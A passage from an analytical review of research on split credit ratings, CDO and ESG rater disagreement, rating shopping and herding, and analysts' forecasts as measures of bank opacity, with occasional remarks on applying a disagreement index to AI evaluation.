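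Random error is largely compatible with the opacity explanation, because errors should be larger when a company is harder to judge. If bonds are spread evenly between the top and bottom of each grade, the average gap between the two published grades equals the average distance between the agencies' underlying estimates. In Morgan's data this gap was 0.83 notches for banks and 0.65 for other companies, so even if random error caused every split, the errors were larger for banks. Random error cannot explain why splits would lean in one direction or keep happening to the same companies.

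Livingston, Naranjo and Zhou, in *Asset Opaqueness and Split Bond Ratings*, tested both points on 1,779 bonds that industrial companies issued between 1983 and 2000. They left out banks and utilities, so their results do not depend on the special features of banking. The agencies split on 49 percent of the bonds. The team then compared the splits with seven other signs of opacity:

- the size of the company
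- its market value relative to its accounting value, which is high for young, growing firms
- the share of intangible assets, such as brands and patents
- the spread of stock analysts' earnings forecasts
- the number of analysts following the company, relative to its size
- the maturity of the bond
- the part of the stock's trading cost that protects dealers against better-informed traders

The first six measures predicted splits in the expected direction, but the trading-cost measure did not. A typical difference between companies (one standard deviation) on any one of the six changed the chance of a split by only roughly 3 to 4 percentage points.

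Two of the six are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The spread of analysts' forecasts is itself a measure of disagreement, so its link with split ratings shows that analysts and rating agencies tend to disagree about the same companies, but doesn't quite confirm that those companies are opaque. Maturity is a bigger problem. Livingston and colleagues expected fewer splits on long bonds, because transparent companies find it easier to borrow for long periods. Morgan had expected more, because the distant future is harder to judge. Each found what they expected, and each result was taken to support the opacity explanation. Both may be right, since the samples differ, but maturity is a weak test of that explanation if either result can count as confirmation.

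Moody's was the harsher rater in 58 percent of the splits. To see whether this depended on opacity, the team combined their seven signs into an index and divided the bonds into an opaque half and a transparent half. Moody's was harsher by an average of 0.15 notches in the opaque half and 0.08 in the transparent half, which they count as support for Morgan's model. However, the gap is mostly because the opaque half had more and wider splits. Moody's was harsher in nearly the same share of splits in each half, 59 percent in the opaque half and 57 percent in the transparent half.

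The evidence that splits persist is stronger. About two thirds of the bonds that started with split ratings still had them four years later, and about two thirds of those that started without a split still had none. Some of this is inertia, since agencies often leave a rating unchanged for years. Comparing different bonds from the same company, issued about five years apart on average, is a better test. Of the companies whose first bond in the sample had a split rating, 64 percent also had a split on their last, compared with 43 percent of those whose first bond had no split.

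Ederington had also suggested that the two agencies could easily have swapped positions on another day. Livingston, Naranjo and Zhou (2008), in *Split bond ratings and rating migration*, tested this on 9,431 bonds, this time including those of financial companies and utilities. Of the bonds that Moody's had initially rated lower than the other agency did, it still rated 55 percent lower four years later and only 14 percent higher. About 30 percent of the splits had disappeared by then. The agency with the higher initial rating was also more likely than usual to downgrade the bond within a year, as one would expect if it had sometimes been too generous by mistake. Random error therefore probably explains a fair number of splits, but not why certain companies keep receiving them.

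### Later studies of banks

Gu (2011), in *Three Essays on Opacity, Corporate Governance, and Credit Ratings*, repeated Morgan's comparison with 25,652 US bonds from 1991 to 2010. Banks again had more split ratings than other issuers, at 65 percent against 46 percent, and the difference remained after similar controls. Insurers, which raters disagreed about most in Morgan's data, were now much closer to other issuers, with a kappa of 0.42, up from 0.09. The cause of the high disagreement about insurers in the 1980s was therefore apparently not a permanent feature of insurance.

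The most striking change was among banks, whose kappa fell from 0.37 in the 1990s to 0.05 in the 2000s, so the agencies agreed on them barely more often than they would by chance. The study's other figures suggest something less dramatic than a collapse in transparency as the financial crisis approached. The correlation between the two agencies' bank ratings rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84, which means they ranked the banks in much the same order as before. But S&P was now harsher by an average of 1.05 notches, and the average gap in either direction was 1.18 notches, so over nine tenths of the total disagreement came from S&P rating banks lower.

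So most of the disagreement was a difference in strictness. That could still be a sign of opacity, since Morgan's model predicts that a cautious agency's ratings will fall further below its rival's in a sector that is hard to judge. But Moody's was the harsher agency on banks in Morgan's data, and by the 2000s S&P was much harsher on banks, while Moody's was still slightly harsher on non-banks. A general difference in caution can't explain that change. It seems more likely that the agencies had adopted different approaches to banks in particular, which kappa alone could not have revealed.

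Kladakis, Chen and Bellos (2020), in *Bank Asset and Informational Quality*, studied 699 banks in 84 countries between 2005 and 2018, and added a third agency, Fitch. They used ratings of the banks as a whole, so the features of individual bonds could not affect the results. Their sample included only banks, so the study can show which banks cause more disagreement but not whether banks cause more than other firms.

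Banks in the sample had wider splits if they held more problem loans, meaning loans that borrowers were failing to repay or seemed unlikely to repay. The chance that Moody's and S&P would differ by more than one notch was 12 percentage points higher for a bank with many problem loans (the 90th percentile) than for one with few (the 10th). This result held in the United States, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, but for Moody's and Fitch it held only in the European Union.

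There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The regressions leave out banks with ratings below investment grade, partly because including them made the results less statistically significant, which is a poor reason to leave data out. The pattern is also faint without the regression. Moody's and S&P differed by an average of 0.97 notches on banks with many problem loans and 0.95 on the rest, and kappa, a measure of agreement, was higher for the banks with many.

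Measured agreement also depended on which agencies were compared. For the same set of banks, kappa was 0.34 between S&P and Fitch but 0.23 between Moody's and Fitch. An index based on the first pair would make these banks look noticeably more transparent than one based on the second.

The studies' findings differ most on capital. In Morgan's data, rating agencies disagreed less about banks with more capital. Iannotta's 2006 study of European bank bonds, like Morgan's, found that riskier assets lead to split ratings, but it found that more capital made splits more likely.

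| Study | Banks | Disagreement when a bank has more capital |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan | US, 1983–1993 | Lower |
| Iannotta | European | Higher |
| Gu | US, 1991–2010 | Higher at banks that did not issue mortgage securities, lower at banks that did |
| Kladakis and colleagues | 84 countries, 2005–2018 | No significant difference |

Gu repeats a suggestion from Iannotta that could reconcile these findings. A bank may hold extra capital because its assets are worse than its balance sheet categories reveal. Capital would then make a bank easier to trust but also be a sign of hidden problems, and the result would depend on which effect was stronger in a particular sample. This explanation is reasonable, but it was devised to fit a surprising result. The finding that loans and other risky assets are associated with more disagreement has held up better across the studies than any finding about capital.

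### When the rules for raters change

All these studies treat the agencies' rating behaviour as constant and attribute changes in their disagreement to the companies. Ainsworth, Huang and Svec's *The Causes and Consequences of Split Credit Ratings* examines a change in the agencies' own situation. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, made it easier to sue or penalise rating agencies for inaccurate ratings. It also required them to consider credible information from sources other than the bond's issuer.

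Among 1,468 new bonds from companies outside finance and utilities, the share with split ratings rose from 52 percent before the law to 58 percent after it. The team found no such effect on bonds from the other G7 countries, which the law did not cover. The largest increase, 15 to 20 percentage points, was for investment-grade and borderline bonds issued when the company had not recently announced its earnings. The share did not increase significantly when both agencies had fresh earnings figures.

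Ainsworth and colleagues think that the threat of lawsuits made each agency do more research of its own, and that the agencies' results differed most when there was little public information. If so, this is a real example of a problem that the model of Barron and colleagues predicts, that evaluators with better private information disagree more. The companies were probably no harder to understand in 2011 than in 2009, and the agencies may have understood them better. Yet anyone using split ratings to measure opacity would have concluded that American industry had become more opaque. The law also weakened the agencies' incentive to give paying clients generous grades near important boundaries, so extra research may not be the only change in the agencies that increased their disagreement.

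### Countries as borrowers

Governments also receive credit ratings, though they are very different borrowers from banks. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2017), in *What drives differences of opinion in sovereign ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave to 64 countries between 1997 and 2011. They counted differences in outlook as well as in grade. On a typical day, each pair of agencies disagreed about 53 to 67 percent of the countries they both rated.

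The main finding is that the agencies' differences were less stable in countries with higher political risk, as measured by World Bank scores for things such as corruption and the rule of law. A one-point fall in the rule-of-law score, roughly the typical difference between countries, went with an increase of about a fifth of a notch in the variability of the gap between two agencies' ratings. This is a large effect, since the average variability was itself only about a fifth of a notch. It came almost entirely from countries outside Europe. A more direct measure of secrecy, how long a country had had a freedom of information law, made no difference in the full sample. In emerging countries outside Europe, longer-standing laws went with steadier differences between Moody's and Fitch, but not between the other pairs of agencies.

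Vu and colleagues used an unusual measure of disagreement, which makes these results hard to compare with the bond studies. They measured how much the gap between two agencies' ratings changed during a year, not how wide it was. If Moody's and S&P stayed three notches apart all year, that would count as zero disagreement. The measure is good at detecting countries where events keep making the ratings out of date, but it ignores long-lasting splits, which Livingston and colleagues took as further support for the opacity explanation.

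The sovereign studies suggest that agencies also disagree because they use different methods, a cause distinct from both opacity and random error. Earlier work that Vu and colleagues review found that the agencies considered different economic factors in emerging countries and weighted them differently. Smaller agencies also tended to rate countries in their home region more favorably. For these reasons, two agencies could disagree about a country even if both had complete information about it.

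Vu and colleagues found that S&P tended to give countries the lowest ratings. They took this as evidence against random error and in favour of opacity, which is a standard argument in the field. A lopsided pattern does count against pure random error, but a difference in method or strictness would also produce it, without any opacity. S&P was harshest on countries while Moody's was harsher on US industrial companies, which seems easier to explain by methods that vary with the type of borrower.

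### From a group of bonds to a single bank

The bond studies establish a difference between banks and other companies, but it is too small to reveal much about any one issuer. Suppose an unnamed bond is equally likely to come from a bank or from another company. Given Morgan's raw split rates of 62.9 percent for banks and 50.0 percent for other companies, a split rating raises the chance that the bond comes from a bank to 62.9 / (62.9 + 50.0), or 56 percent. If the rating is not split, the chance falls to 43 percent. Either result is weak evidence of whether the issuer is a bank, and judging how opaque a particular bank is requires a finer distinction.

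A researcher would need about 230 independent bonds in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level. Morgan had 848 bonds from banks and 7,014 from other companies, and could also adjust for risk, maturity and size.

Nobody can collect evidence on that scale about a single bank. The average bank in Morgan's sample issued about four bonds in ten years. Each agency's ratings of those bonds would rest largely on the same view of the bank, so they were not independent tests of how well outsiders understood it. If a bank has a split rating, the cause could be hidden loans, an agency that is strict with banks, disagreement between the agencies about the government's willingness to rescue it, or a true risk near the boundary between two grades.

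The absence of a split doesn't prove that a company is transparent, either. Livingston and colleagues followed 744 industrial bonds that the agencies had initially rated the same, and 171 of them developed split ratings within two years. The companies behind those 171 had already looked more opaque than the others on six of the seven signs of opacity when they issued the bonds. Their first ratings may have matched because the agencies' different estimates happened to fall within the same grade.

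## Structured finance and ESG ratings, where agreement and disagreement misled

Moody's and S&P gave different ratings to about half of ordinary company bonds, but before the 2008 financial crisis they agreed almost completely about securities that were much harder to understand, such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells investors claims on the payments from that pool. The claims come in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes losses first, so the top one loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults.

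### Matching grades from different assumptions

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, collected ratings for 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion in tranches rated AAA, the top grade. Among tranches that both agencies had rated and at least one had graded AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3 percent of the capital. Agreement is easier at the top of the scale because neither agency can go higher, but a disagreement index based on these grades would still have made CDOs look like some of the most transparent securities on the market.

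The agencies' working assumptions differed much more. To rate a CDO, an agency estimates how likely the assets in the pool are to default and how strongly the defaults will cluster. A model then uses both estimates to calculate what share of the deal can be rated AAA. Clustering affects how likely losses are to reach the top tranche. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the top tranche takes losses only after 30 defaults. Losses will practically never reach that tranche if the loans default independently, but there is a 10 percent chance they will if the loans all default together or not at all.

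Griffin and colleagues collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 deals. The default probabilities differed by 30.3 percent on average and the default correlations by 57.2 percent. The team ran both sets through a copy of S&P's model to remove any difference between the agencies' models. The share of a deal that could be rated AAA still differed by an average of 6 percentage points, a large gap when a junior tranche may be only 2 to 5 percent of the deal.

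The agencies reached the same grades by departing from their models. If a model allowed 70 percent of a deal to be AAA and the agency approved 80 percent, the adjustment was 10 percentage points. When Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P made an upward adjustment of about 7 points. When S&P's assumptions allowed 10 points more AAA than Moody's, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5 points.

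The two agencies did not discuss their ratings with each other, but the investment bank selling the deal could tell one what rating the other was likely to give. It could also drop an agency. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official US inquiry into the crisis that he had refused one especially doubtful deal. The banker brought in another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

Deals with larger upward adjustments were more likely to be downgraded later. An increase of one standard deviation in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a later downgrade by 93 percent, and the equivalent figure for Moody's was 32 to 42 percent. If the agencies had been adjusting for something their models left out, such as the skill of the people managing the pool, these deals should have held up at least as well as others. The agencies' original disagreement also reappeared during the crisis,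 when S&P tended to downgrade a deal further than Moody's did if it had originally considered the pool riskier.

Competition explains less well why S&P's ratings also moved towards Moody's model when S&P's own model was the more generous, since S&P was then under no pressure to match a rival. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks designed their deals around Moody's model, so the AAA tranches S&P had to approve were smaller than its own model allowed. The actual tranches were closer in size to what Moody's model allowed, which fits this suggestion, but S&P may also have used information that the researchers could not see.

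Investors accepted a slightly lower yield on deals with AAA ratings from both agencies, which Griffin and colleagues estimate was worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal, three times the usual rating fee. Yet the second AAA was no sign of quality, since the odds of an event of default, a formal notice that a deal has broken its terms, were roughly a third as high for deals with only one of the two ratings as for deals with both. The comparison is somewhat fragile, because deals with a single rating made up only 11 percent of the sample and their advantage came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007.

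Agencies can therefore give the same grade while still disagreeing about the assumptions behind it. An index for AI should include the estimates behind each verdict, such as the probability of a harmful failure, as well as whether the system passed. It is less clear that the hidden gap in assumptions would have measured the opacity of CDOs well. Griffin and colleagues used the direction of the gap in their regressions on downgrades, which tests whether the more pessimistic agency later became the harsher one. Testing the gap as a measure of opacity would require checking whether deals with a larger gap in either direction were harder to predict.

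### Shopping and catering

In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the favourable ones. In rating catering, an agency softens its rating to win or keep the issuer's business. Both practices inflate published ratings and reduce visible disagreement, but shopping can do so even when every agency is honest.

Suppose five honest agencies privately grade a security 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. The average is 3.4 and the variance is 1.3. If the issuer publishes only the best two grades, the public sees an average of 4.5 and a variance of 0.5. A rule that forced issuers to disclose every rating they requested would restore the missing disagreement. It would not help against catering, because an agency that caters never issues the lower grade.

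Shopping alone cannot easily explain the CDO results. If agencies had kept to their standards, deals rated AAA by both should have been better than deals that could get only one AAA rating, but they were worse. Shopping and catering are still hard to separate, because an agency has a reason to cater to an issuer only if the issuer can take its business elsewhere.

There is also some evidence of ratings shopping, in which issuers choose the agency most likely to be generous. Moody's published a series of studies rating securities that issuers had not asked it to rate. Croce, Lugo and Faff report in *Rating Alignment, Rating Shopping and Reputation of Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's differed from the other agencies more on these securities than on those it had been hired to rate. Published ratings would then understate how much the agencies disagree. Moody's had a commercial interest in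 this conclusion because it was complaining about losing business to its rivals, but the effect is in the direction one would expect from shopping.

### Herding among rating agencies

Evaluators can also converge without pressure from the party they rate. An agency may follow another because the other seems to have information it lacks, or because it wants to protect its reputation. It will look incompetent if it alone is wrong, but can blame an unforeseeable shock if the other agencies are wrong too.

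Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, looked for herding in the ratings of 9,242 subprime mortgage-backed tranches that at least one agency downgraded or considered downgrading between June 2007 and July 2011. They estimated how much one agency's downgrade raised the rate at which another agency then downgraded the same tranche.

| Agency that might follow | After a downgrade by Moody's | After a downgrade by S&P | After a downgrade by Fitch |
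|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | +141% | +21% |
| S&P | +145% | – | +68% |
| Fitch | +59% | +65% | – |

Moody's and S&P reacted strongly to each other and less to Fitch, which had a smaller market share and a weaker reputation. Lugo and colleagues take this as support for theories in which agencies follow rivals with better reputations. The theories also predict that Fitch follows the other two more than they follow Fitch. Fitch did react more strongly to Moody's than Moody's did to Fitch, but Fitch and S&P reacted to each other about equally.

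All three agencies may have been reacting to the same bad news about mortgages. The team adjusted for loan quality and for the shrinking cushion of collateral behind each tranche, but the agencies may have had other information in common. Lugo and colleagues reply that common news cannot explain why Fitch's downgrades had less effect on the other agencies, especially as Fitch usually moved first, downgrading before S&P on 64 percent of the tranches they both rated. But common news could explain this if Fitch's downgrades were less accurate. They would then coincide less with real trouble, and the other agencies would seem to ignore them even if none of them was herding.

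Where Fitch's and S&P's ratings differed before the crisis, they were 13 to 23 percentage points more likely to match by July 2011 if Fitch's had been higher. Fitch apparently lowered its ratings to match S&P's more readily than S&P did to match Fitch's.

An evaluator can make its rating more accurate by following a better-informed rival, so herding isn't always a mistake. It is still a problem for a disagreement index, because the verdicts converge without the system becoming any easier to understand.

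Herding can also weaken suddenly, which makes measured disagreement jump. In their earlier paper, Croce and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of subprime mortgage securities before and after the crisis began. The two agencies became clearly less aligned, and S&P, which had been more generous, cut its ratings more. The researchers think each agency became more concerned about its reputation and so judged more independently. Their sample may exaggerate the change, because it includes only securities that an agency had downgraded or put on a watchlist, and a downgrade by one agency can create a gap. Even so, a disagreement index based on these ratings would have been low in early 2007, when outsiders badly misunderstood the securities, and would have risen as losses made their true quality clearer.

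### The third rater as a tie-breaker

Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds usually paid for ratings from both Moody's and S&P, which left less room for shopping between the two, but they could still choose whether to add a third. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) used large US bond issues from 2000 to 2008 to study why some issuers also paid for a rating from Fitch.

Issuers seem to have paid for a third rating because of the rules that banks, insurers and pension funds follow. Many of these investors must limit their holdings of bonds below investment grade, or hold more capital against them. The usual rule was to count the lower of two ratings, or the middle of three. So if Moody's rated a bond just above the investment-grade line and S&P rated it just below, the bond was officially junk. A Fitch rating above the line would make it investment grade, and one below would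 change nothing, so the issuer risked only the fee.

About 25 percent of added Fitch ratings raised the bond's official rating. For bonds at the investment-grade boundary, yields fell if Fitch rated them investment grade and did not change if Fitch rated them below it. The difference was about 40 basis points, or 0.4 percentage points. Away from the boundary, a Fitch rating had no noticeable effect on yields.

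Bongaerts and colleagues also compared how well the three agencies' ratings predicted defaults within a year. Fitch's ratings did not improve predictions based on Moody's and S&P's, although those two agencies' ratings did improve predictions based on Fitch's. The researchers conclude that issuers bought the third opinion mainly for its regulatory value and that investors learned little about the bond from it. They acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate because issuers chose whether to hire Fitch, but a benefit that appears only at the boundary is difficult to explain otherwise.

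This kind of selection can raise or lower an index. Suppose the first two agencies are one notch apart, which gives a variance of 0.5. If a third agency matches the higher rating, the variance falls to 0.33. If its rating is one notch above that, the variance rises to 1. In both cases the number of evaluators depends on the earlier ratings, so an analyst can't treat the panel as a random sample of competent opinion. AI developers who choose their own assessors could create the same problem.

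### What ESG raters disagree about

ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, such as emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. Investors pay for most of these ratings, so companies have little chance to shop for favourable ones. Without the pressure to agree that such shopping creates, ESG raters disagree far more than credit agencies do.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings have a correlation of about 0.99. The team obtained the 709 separate indicators behind the scores and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety. They then estimated how much weight each rater gave each category, and split the divergence between raters into three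 parts:

- **Scope (38 percent):** raters consider different topics. One may count a company's lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement (56 percent):** raters assess the same topic with different indicators. One may judge labour practices by how many workers leave, another by how many take the company to court.
- **Weight (6 percent):** raters give the same topic a different importance.

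A made-up company can illustrate the difference between measurement, scope and weight. Rater A scores it 80 for labour and 40 for emissions, for an average of 60. Rater B agrees about emissions but looks at court cases and gives only 50 for labour, so its average is 45, a 15-point gap from measurement. Rater B also counts lobbying, where the company scores 15, and this difference in scope lowers the average by another 10 points, to 35. Finally, Rater B gives lobbying half the total weight and the other topics a quarter each, which lowers the score by another 5 points, to 30.

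Disagreements over scope and weight are about what good conduct means, and they would remain even if every company opened all its files. Difficulty in seeing into companies could therefore explain at most 56 percent of the divergence. The true share is probably much lower, because choosing between staff turnover and court cases as a measure is also partly a choice about what to ask. The correlation between raters was only 0.59 even for whether the same person is both chair of the board and chief executive, which anyone can look up.

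The exact shares depend on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the divergence to scope, since the raters had no indicators in common. Using categories from an accounting standards body gave similar results, which is reassuring, but those categories are even broader.

Part of the measurement gap came from a rater effect, or halo effect. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in the others. This explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores after accounting for the company and the category. An index that treated each category as a separate test would count one difference in overall impression many times. The effect also makes disagreements in different categories less likely to cancel out in the total.

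Some disagreements cancel out when component scores are combined. The average correlation between ESG raters was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for environmental scores as a whole. The CDO rating agencies also agreed more on the final grade than on its components, though at least partly because they adjusted their grades to match. In both fields, measuring disagreement only in the overall rating would miss much of the disagreement about its components.

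Berg (2025), in a later summary also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the divergence to last because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but nothing equally definite happens to a company with poor ESG conduct. Raters therefore have no common result to learn from, and researchers cannot easily tell who was wrong. Many judgments about AI, such as whether a model's values are good, also lack a definite outcome to check them against.

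Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings to make them agree. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from improving it. They also find that the existing scores contain some useful information despite the noise. If regulators imposed one method on all raters, disagreement would fall sharply, but the companies would be no easier to understand.

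### When disclosure increases disagreement

If disagreement measures opacity, it should fall when a company reveals more about itself. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that disagreement among ESG raters instead rose with disclosure. Their study, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2022, covers 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of scores from up to three raters, and disclosure with Bloomberg's index of how much ESG information a company reveals.

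Raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, and more about the same company in years when it disclosed more. The researchers also examined countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Disagreement about the affected companies tended to rise afterwards, relative to disagreement about companies elsewhere. This is the most persuasive of their tests, because the affected companies did not choose whether to disclose.

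Christensen and colleagues explain the result by what raters do when they have no information. If one company doesn't report on an issue that matters in its industry, raters tend to assume the worst. If almost no company in the industry reports on it, they tend to assign an average score. Raters agree in these cases because they use similar rules of thumb. Once a company publishes its injury rate, for example, each rater has to judge whether the number is good or bad, and their judgments differ.

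When the software company Workday adopted a more detailed reporting standard for 2015, its sustainability report grew from 54 to 98 pages. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

The agreement among poorly informed raters fits the model of Barron and colleagues, but the rise in disagreement does not, because the model assumes that everyone interprets public information the same way. ESG raters read the same public report and reach different conclusions, so each rater's interpretation acts like private information.

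The effect of disclosure came mainly from environmental and social scores, and Christensen and colleagues attribute this to a broader consensus on what good governance is. But in Berg and colleagues' data, raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. The two studies used different raters and companies, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the low correlation makes the consensus doubtful.

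The main measure of disagreement also mixes differences of opinion with differences in how raters use the scale. Christensen and colleagues put all the scores on a range from 0 to 100 but did not equalise their spreads. Thomson Reuters' scores had a standard deviation of 24.5, and Sustainalytics' only 9.8. If both raters had the same average score and agreed that a company was one standard deviation above it, their scores would still differ by almost 15 points. This may help explain why the study found the most disagreement about companies with very low or very high average scores and the least about those in the middle.

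Later research has not settled whether disclosure increases disagreement. *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?* (Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed less about US companies that voluntarily published ESG reports, and that longer reports went with less disagreement. However, companies with a clear story to tell may be both more willing to publish and easier to rate. The team's own summary of the work, *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), puts the number of such reports from US public companies at more than 2,100 in 2021, up from fewer than 500 in 2010, a period when reporting was still voluntary.

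The form of disclosure may matter more than the amount. Cheng, Lou and Yang found in *ESG Reporting Divergence* that raters disagreed more when US companies' reports were less alike. This fits Christensen and colleagues' explanation, since raters have to use more judgement when reports are hard to compare. *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, a review by Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues of research from 2002 to 2024, concludes that disclosure can reduce disagreement, but that the result depends on the kind of disclosure and the institutions around it.

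Researchers have usually found that better disclosure goes with fewer split credit ratings, probably because analysts broadly agree on what a debt ratio or a profit margin means. AI evaluation seems closer to ESG ratings for now, so auditors might disagree more about a model after its developer publishes extensive safety test results.

### The direction of each bias

The table lists the main confounds from the studies of credit and ESG ratings. "Too low" means that the index understates the object's opacity, and "too high" means that it overstates it. Because the index can be biased in either direction, a rise could come from weaker herding as easily as from greater opacity.

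| Confound | How it arises | Bias in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | An evaluator softens its verdict to match a more lenient rival | Too low |
| Shopping | The rated party publishes only the favourable verdicts | Too low |
| Herding | Evaluators follow one another | Too low |
| Shared rules of thumb | Evaluators fill gaps in the evidence in the same way | Too low |
| Shared error | All the evaluators rely on the same misleading information | Too low |
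| Coarse grades | Different estimates fall within one grade, or similar estimates fall on either side of a boundary | Too low within a grade, too high near a boundary |
| Selective extra opinions | The rated party adds an evaluator after seeing the first verdicts | Either |
| Different scope or weights | Evaluators disagree about which topics matter and how much | Too high |
| Different indicators | Evaluators use different evidence for the same topic | Too high |
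| Halo effect | An evaluator's overall impression affects its score in every category | Too high |
| Strictness and use of the scale | Some evaluators grade more harshly or spread their scores more widely | Too high |
| More private research | Evaluators who had relied on a common source gather evidence of their own | Too high at first, because disagreement rises as uncertainty falls |
| Doubt about a third party | Evaluators disagree about whether a government would rescue a bank | Too high |

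## Disagreement among forecasters of bank earnings, the economy and AI

Unlike ESG ratings, analysts' earnings forecasts can be checked against the accounts a company later publishes. Researchers can therefore measure how wrong the forecasters were as well as how much they disagreed, and the formula for total uncertainty requires both.

### Analysts' forecasts as a measure of bank opacity

Researchers derive two measures of a bank's opacity from stock analysts' estimates of its earnings per share. One is the dispersion of the estimates. The other is the forecast error, the difference between the average estimate and the earnings the bank later reports. If three analysts expect $1.90, $2.00 and $2.10 a share, the standard deviation of their estimates is $0.10. If the bank then reports $1.50, the forecast error is $0.50. Fosu, Agyei-Boapeah and colleagues argue in *How does banking market power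 affect bank opacity?* that analysts are a good test because they specialise in one industry and have some access to managers. If even they predict badly, the bank is probably hard to understand.

Bruno, Marino and Nocera (2023), in *Internal Ratings, Non-Performing Loans, and Bank Opacity*, used both measures to study a change in regulation. International rules agreed in 2004 let banks calculate their required capital from their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. In an advanced version, banks also estimate how much they would lose on each default. Banks that use these internal models must publish much more detail about their loans.

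The change could have made banks easier to understand, because more detail should help analysts, or harder, because several earlier studies had found banks using their own models to understate their risks. For large listed European banks from 2008 to 2015, analysts made smaller errors and disagreed less when a bank applied internal models to more of its loans. Merely adopting the models did not have this effect. Problem loans usually made a bank's earnings harder to predict, but not if the bank used the advanced models for at least 21 percent of its lending.

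Bruno and colleagues think the extra disclosure explains the result better than improved risk management does. In this respect bank earnings resemble credit ratings more than ESG ratings. To check whether transparent banks were simply more willing to adopt the models, the team predicted each bank's use from the average among other banks in its country, and the result held. But a demanding national regulator could still have pushed all its banks both to use internal models and to publish fuller reports.

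Errors fell along with disagreement, so the analysts had probably learned something rather than just agreeing on the same flattering figures. But they had become better at predicting earnings, and a bank can report steady profits for years while understating its risk of a very large loss.

Fosu, Ntim and colleagues (2017), in *Bank opacity and risk-taking*, linked analysts' errors and dispersion to the danger of failure at US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2013. They measured safety mainly by the Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which profit would have to fall to bankrupt the bank:

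Z = (return on assets + capital ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

Banks that looked opaque to analysts had lower Z-scores. The link was stronger when analysts had been too optimistic, and it was not reliable after the 2007–08 crisis.

Part of this link may be arithmetic. Suppose a bank has capital worth 8 percent of its assets and usually earns 1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Its Z-score is (8 + 1) / 0.5 = 18. If it unexpectedly loses 1 percent, its Z-score falls to 14 or lower, and analysts who expected a profit make a large error. A bad year could therefore lower the Z-score and increase forecast error even at a bank that is easy to understand. This would happen when analysts had been optimistic, which fits the pattern in the study. Fosu and colleagues tried to correct for such problems, but it is hard to be sure they succeeded. Dispersion is less affected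 because analysts make their forecasts before the result is known.

Forecast errors also include plain bad luck, so a measure based on errors alone would call even a roulette wheel opaque.

Different measures of opacity can give opposite answers. In their study of market power at 610 US bank holding companies from 1986 to 2015, Fosu and colleagues found that earnings forecasts had smaller errors and less dispersion for banks that faced less competition, and concluded that competition may make banks more opaque. Jiang, Levine and Lin had concluded in 2016 that competition makes banks less opaque, using accounting signs such as abnormal provisions for bad loans and how often banks had to correct their accounts. The results may differ because a bank with little competition can protect its profit margin, which makes its earnings easier to predict whether or not its accounts are honest.

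### What share trading shows

The analyst studies compare banks only with other banks, so they can't test Morgan's claim that banks are more opaque than other companies. Share trading data can be used to test it, and the results differ from Morgan's. A dealer who buys and sells a bank's shares loses money to traders who know more about the bank, and covers those losses by setting a wider gap between the buying and selling prices. If a company is opaque, insiders and specialists should have a bigger advantage, so the gap should be wider.

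*The 2007-09 Financial Crisis and Bank Opaqueness* (Flannery and Nimalendran, 2010) examined this and other features of trading from January 1990 to September 2009. Until mid-2007, large banks listed on the New York Stock Exchange looked no more opaque than comparison firms, and smaller banks were at most slightly more opaque. During the crisis, both groups of banks became much more opaque. A bank's mix of assets was related to how its shares traded, but no type of asset stood out, whereas Morgan had found that loans and trading assets did.

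Gu's bond sample covered nearly the same period, 1991 to 2010, and banks in it had more split ratings than other issuers, so the difference in dates doesn't explain the conflict.

The two methods seem more likely to measure different things. Dealers worry that some traders know more than others. If nobody understands a bank, no trader has an advantage, and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices can stay narrow. This may be why trading costs failed to predict split ratings in the study by Livingston and colleagues, even though the study's other signs of opacity did.

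Bonds and shares also depend on different facts about a bank. Bondholders mainly need to know whether the bank will fail and whether the government would then rescue its creditors. Shareholders care about ordinary profits as well. A bank with steady earnings and a small, uncertain chance of collapse could therefore have split bond ratings and normal share trading. The rating agencies' different attitudes to banks would add to the splits without affecting share dealers.

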